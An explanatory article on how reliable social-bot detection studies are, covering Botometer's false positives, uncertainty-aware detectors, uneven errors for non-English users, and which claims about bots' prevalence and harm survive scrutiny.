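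The broader conclusions of *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* go too far. Its best estimate of the number of bots following German parties is zero, but finding none in 109 flagged accounts is compatible with up to about 2.7% of all flagged accounts being bots, which would be more than 7,000. The two researchers didn't check any accounts that Botometer had cleared, and a bot that evaded Botometer might have fooled them too. Cresci and colleagues also point out that tests of a single detector can't justify calling the whole field "fundamentally flawed".

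But other researchers have got similar results for Botometer. Gallwitz and Kreil cite *Why do people oppose mask wearing?* (He and colleagues, 2021), which checked 500 accounts by hand and found no bots, although Botometer had flagged 29. Many of those 29 accounts belonged to people who tweeted a lot.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser recommend that every study check a sample of both the flagged and the cleared accounts, with separate samples for different languages and topics. This also solves the problem of borrowed error rates:

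prevalence = flagged share × share of flagged accounts that are bots + cleared share × share of cleared accounts that are bots

In the 5% example, checking 300 flagged and 300 cleared accounts would usually give an estimate between 4% and 6%, a much smaller margin than the correction with 500 known humans gave. This check doesn't require a benchmark, but it does require annotators who can recognise the bots.

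### Attaching uncertainty to each verdict

A score of 0.8 might come from strong evidence or from a guess about an unusual account. *Unmasking Social Bots* (Giroux, Ariyarathne and colleagues, 2024) presents a detector designed to distinguish the two. It is a neural network that learns a range of plausible weights rather than the usual single fixed set. For each account, it draws 10,000 sets of weights from that range and calculates a probability with each. The average is the score, and the spread measures the model's uncertainty. The network also estimates how much uncertainty comes from the data, for instance because some bots and humans have similar features.

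The two kinds of uncertainty combine into one figure, σ. The detector gives a verdict only if

|score − 0.5| > 3σ

An account with a score of 0.8 and a σ of 0.05 counts as a bot, because its score is 0.3 above the threshold of 0.5, which is more than 3σ (0.15). With a σ of 0.12, 3σ is 0.36, so the detector leaves the account unclassified until a person examines it or more data is available.

Using Botometer's features, the detector was 93.9% accurate on all the test accounts, and 97.2% accurate on the rest when it left about 11% of them unclassified. If the same rates applied where 5% of accounts are bots, leaving those accounts unclassified would raise the share of flagged accounts that are bots from about 45% to 67%.

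The benchmark results may well not apply to new kinds of account. Giroux and colleagues pooled 14 datasets from the Bot Repository, balanced the classes and split the accounts at random. Nearly half of the pool came from two collections, one containing only bots and the other only celebrities, so the detector could do well by recognising where an account came from. The test doesn't show whether σ, the detector's uncertainty estimate, rises for a new kind of account. Researchers most need the warning in that case, because a model can be confidently wrong about accounts unlike any it has seen.

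Leaving doubtful accounts unclassified helps a platform decide whom to suspend. It helps less with counting bots, because those accounts must still be counted as either bots or humans, and their mix of the two probably differs from that of the other accounts.

### Errors that fall unevenly

*FATe of Bots* (Ng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on detection methods from 2015 to 2024. About 94% of the methods were trained on data from X, and 84% mainly on posts in English. The paper also tested a multilingual version of BotBuster on nine older datasets. Average accuracy was 98.7% for users who wrote at least 80% of their tweets in English and 96.9% for those who wrote mainly in other languages.

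This gap of 1.8 points means that the error rate was more than twice as high for the second group. The true difference may be smaller, because the figures for RTbust-2019 seem to be a copy of those for Stock-2018, and leaving out RTbust-2019 reduces the gap to just over one point. The published accuracy averages also don't separate missed bots from people wrongly flagged as bots. Missing more bots that write in Spanish is a problem for researchers, while wrongly flagging more people who write in Spanish is unfair to those people.

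Ng and colleagues read 60 Reddit threads about Instagram, Facebook and Twitter to see how false alarms affect people. In 41 of them, users described a platform treating them as a bot. Of the 30 who mentioned consequences, 17 had lost access to their account or had trouble logging in. Nine mentioned appeals, and none had succeeded. Five of them had no way to appeal and four had received no answer. People who got their accounts back quickly have little reason to post about it, so these threads can't be used to estimate how common the problem is. They also concern the platforms' own secret systems, which may make different mistakes from academic detectors. Ng and colleagues suggest that people in some cultures are at greater risk, for example where many users share a device, but they did not measure this.

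Uneven errors also distort research. *Bots' Activity on COVID-19 Pro and Anti-Vaccination Networks* used Botometer on Spanish-language tweets and classed 14.3% of users in the pro-vaccination network and 16.2% in the anti-vaccination network as bots. If Botometer wrongly flagged two more people per hundred in the anti-vaccination network than in the pro-vaccination one, perhaps because they tweeted more, that alone would produce the gap.

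### Which claims about harm survive

Claims about the overall share of bots are the weakest, because they depend directly on the detector's false-positive rate. In the 2022 dispute over Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter, his legal team used Botometer to claim that 33% of "visible accounts" were "false or spam", as Giroux and colleagues recount. Kai-Cheng Yang, who developed the tool, called the figure misleading. A detector that caught 90% of bots and wrongly flagged 30% of humans would flag 33% of accounts even if only 5% were bots. The 33% figure therefore neither confirmed nor disproved Twitter's figure of under 5%.

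The two sides may have been counting different things, since spam accounts and bots only partly overlap. According to *Should we agree to disagree about Twitter's bot problem?*, Twitter also said it suspended more than half a million accounts a day before they could affect the platform, so a count would depend on whether it came before or after those removals. Pew Research Center's 66% and Keller and Klinger's rise from 7.1% to 9.9% have the same basic weakness.

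Comparisons between groups are safer if the detector makes the same mistakes in each, but that is hard to establish. *One Year of COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation on Twitter* avoids a cut-off by comparing whole distributions of scores. The median score was 0.22 for vaccine tweets in general and 0.25 for those linking to unreliable sources. The difference is statistically significant, but Rauchfleisch and Kaiser advise against comparing distributions because they also differ between groups of real people. Similarly, if a detector tends to flag very active people, a study that claims bots post more than humans, or spread more falsehoods, may really be describing those people.

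Dunn and colleagues' conclusion is more reliable, even though nearly all the accounts they counted as bots may have been human. Counting those accounts as human would make the bots' share of vaccine-critical tweets even smaller. The conclusion would be wrong only if Botometer had missed many bots whose tweets users often saw, and nobody has checked the accounts it classified as human.

Claims about confirmed operations, such as those in Twitter's archives of removed accounts, don't depend on a bot detector's accuracy or cut-off. Pote and colleagues' finding that accounts from separate campaigns shared a family of apps depends instead on Twitter having attributed the accounts correctly. It can't show whether the posts changed anyone's mind.
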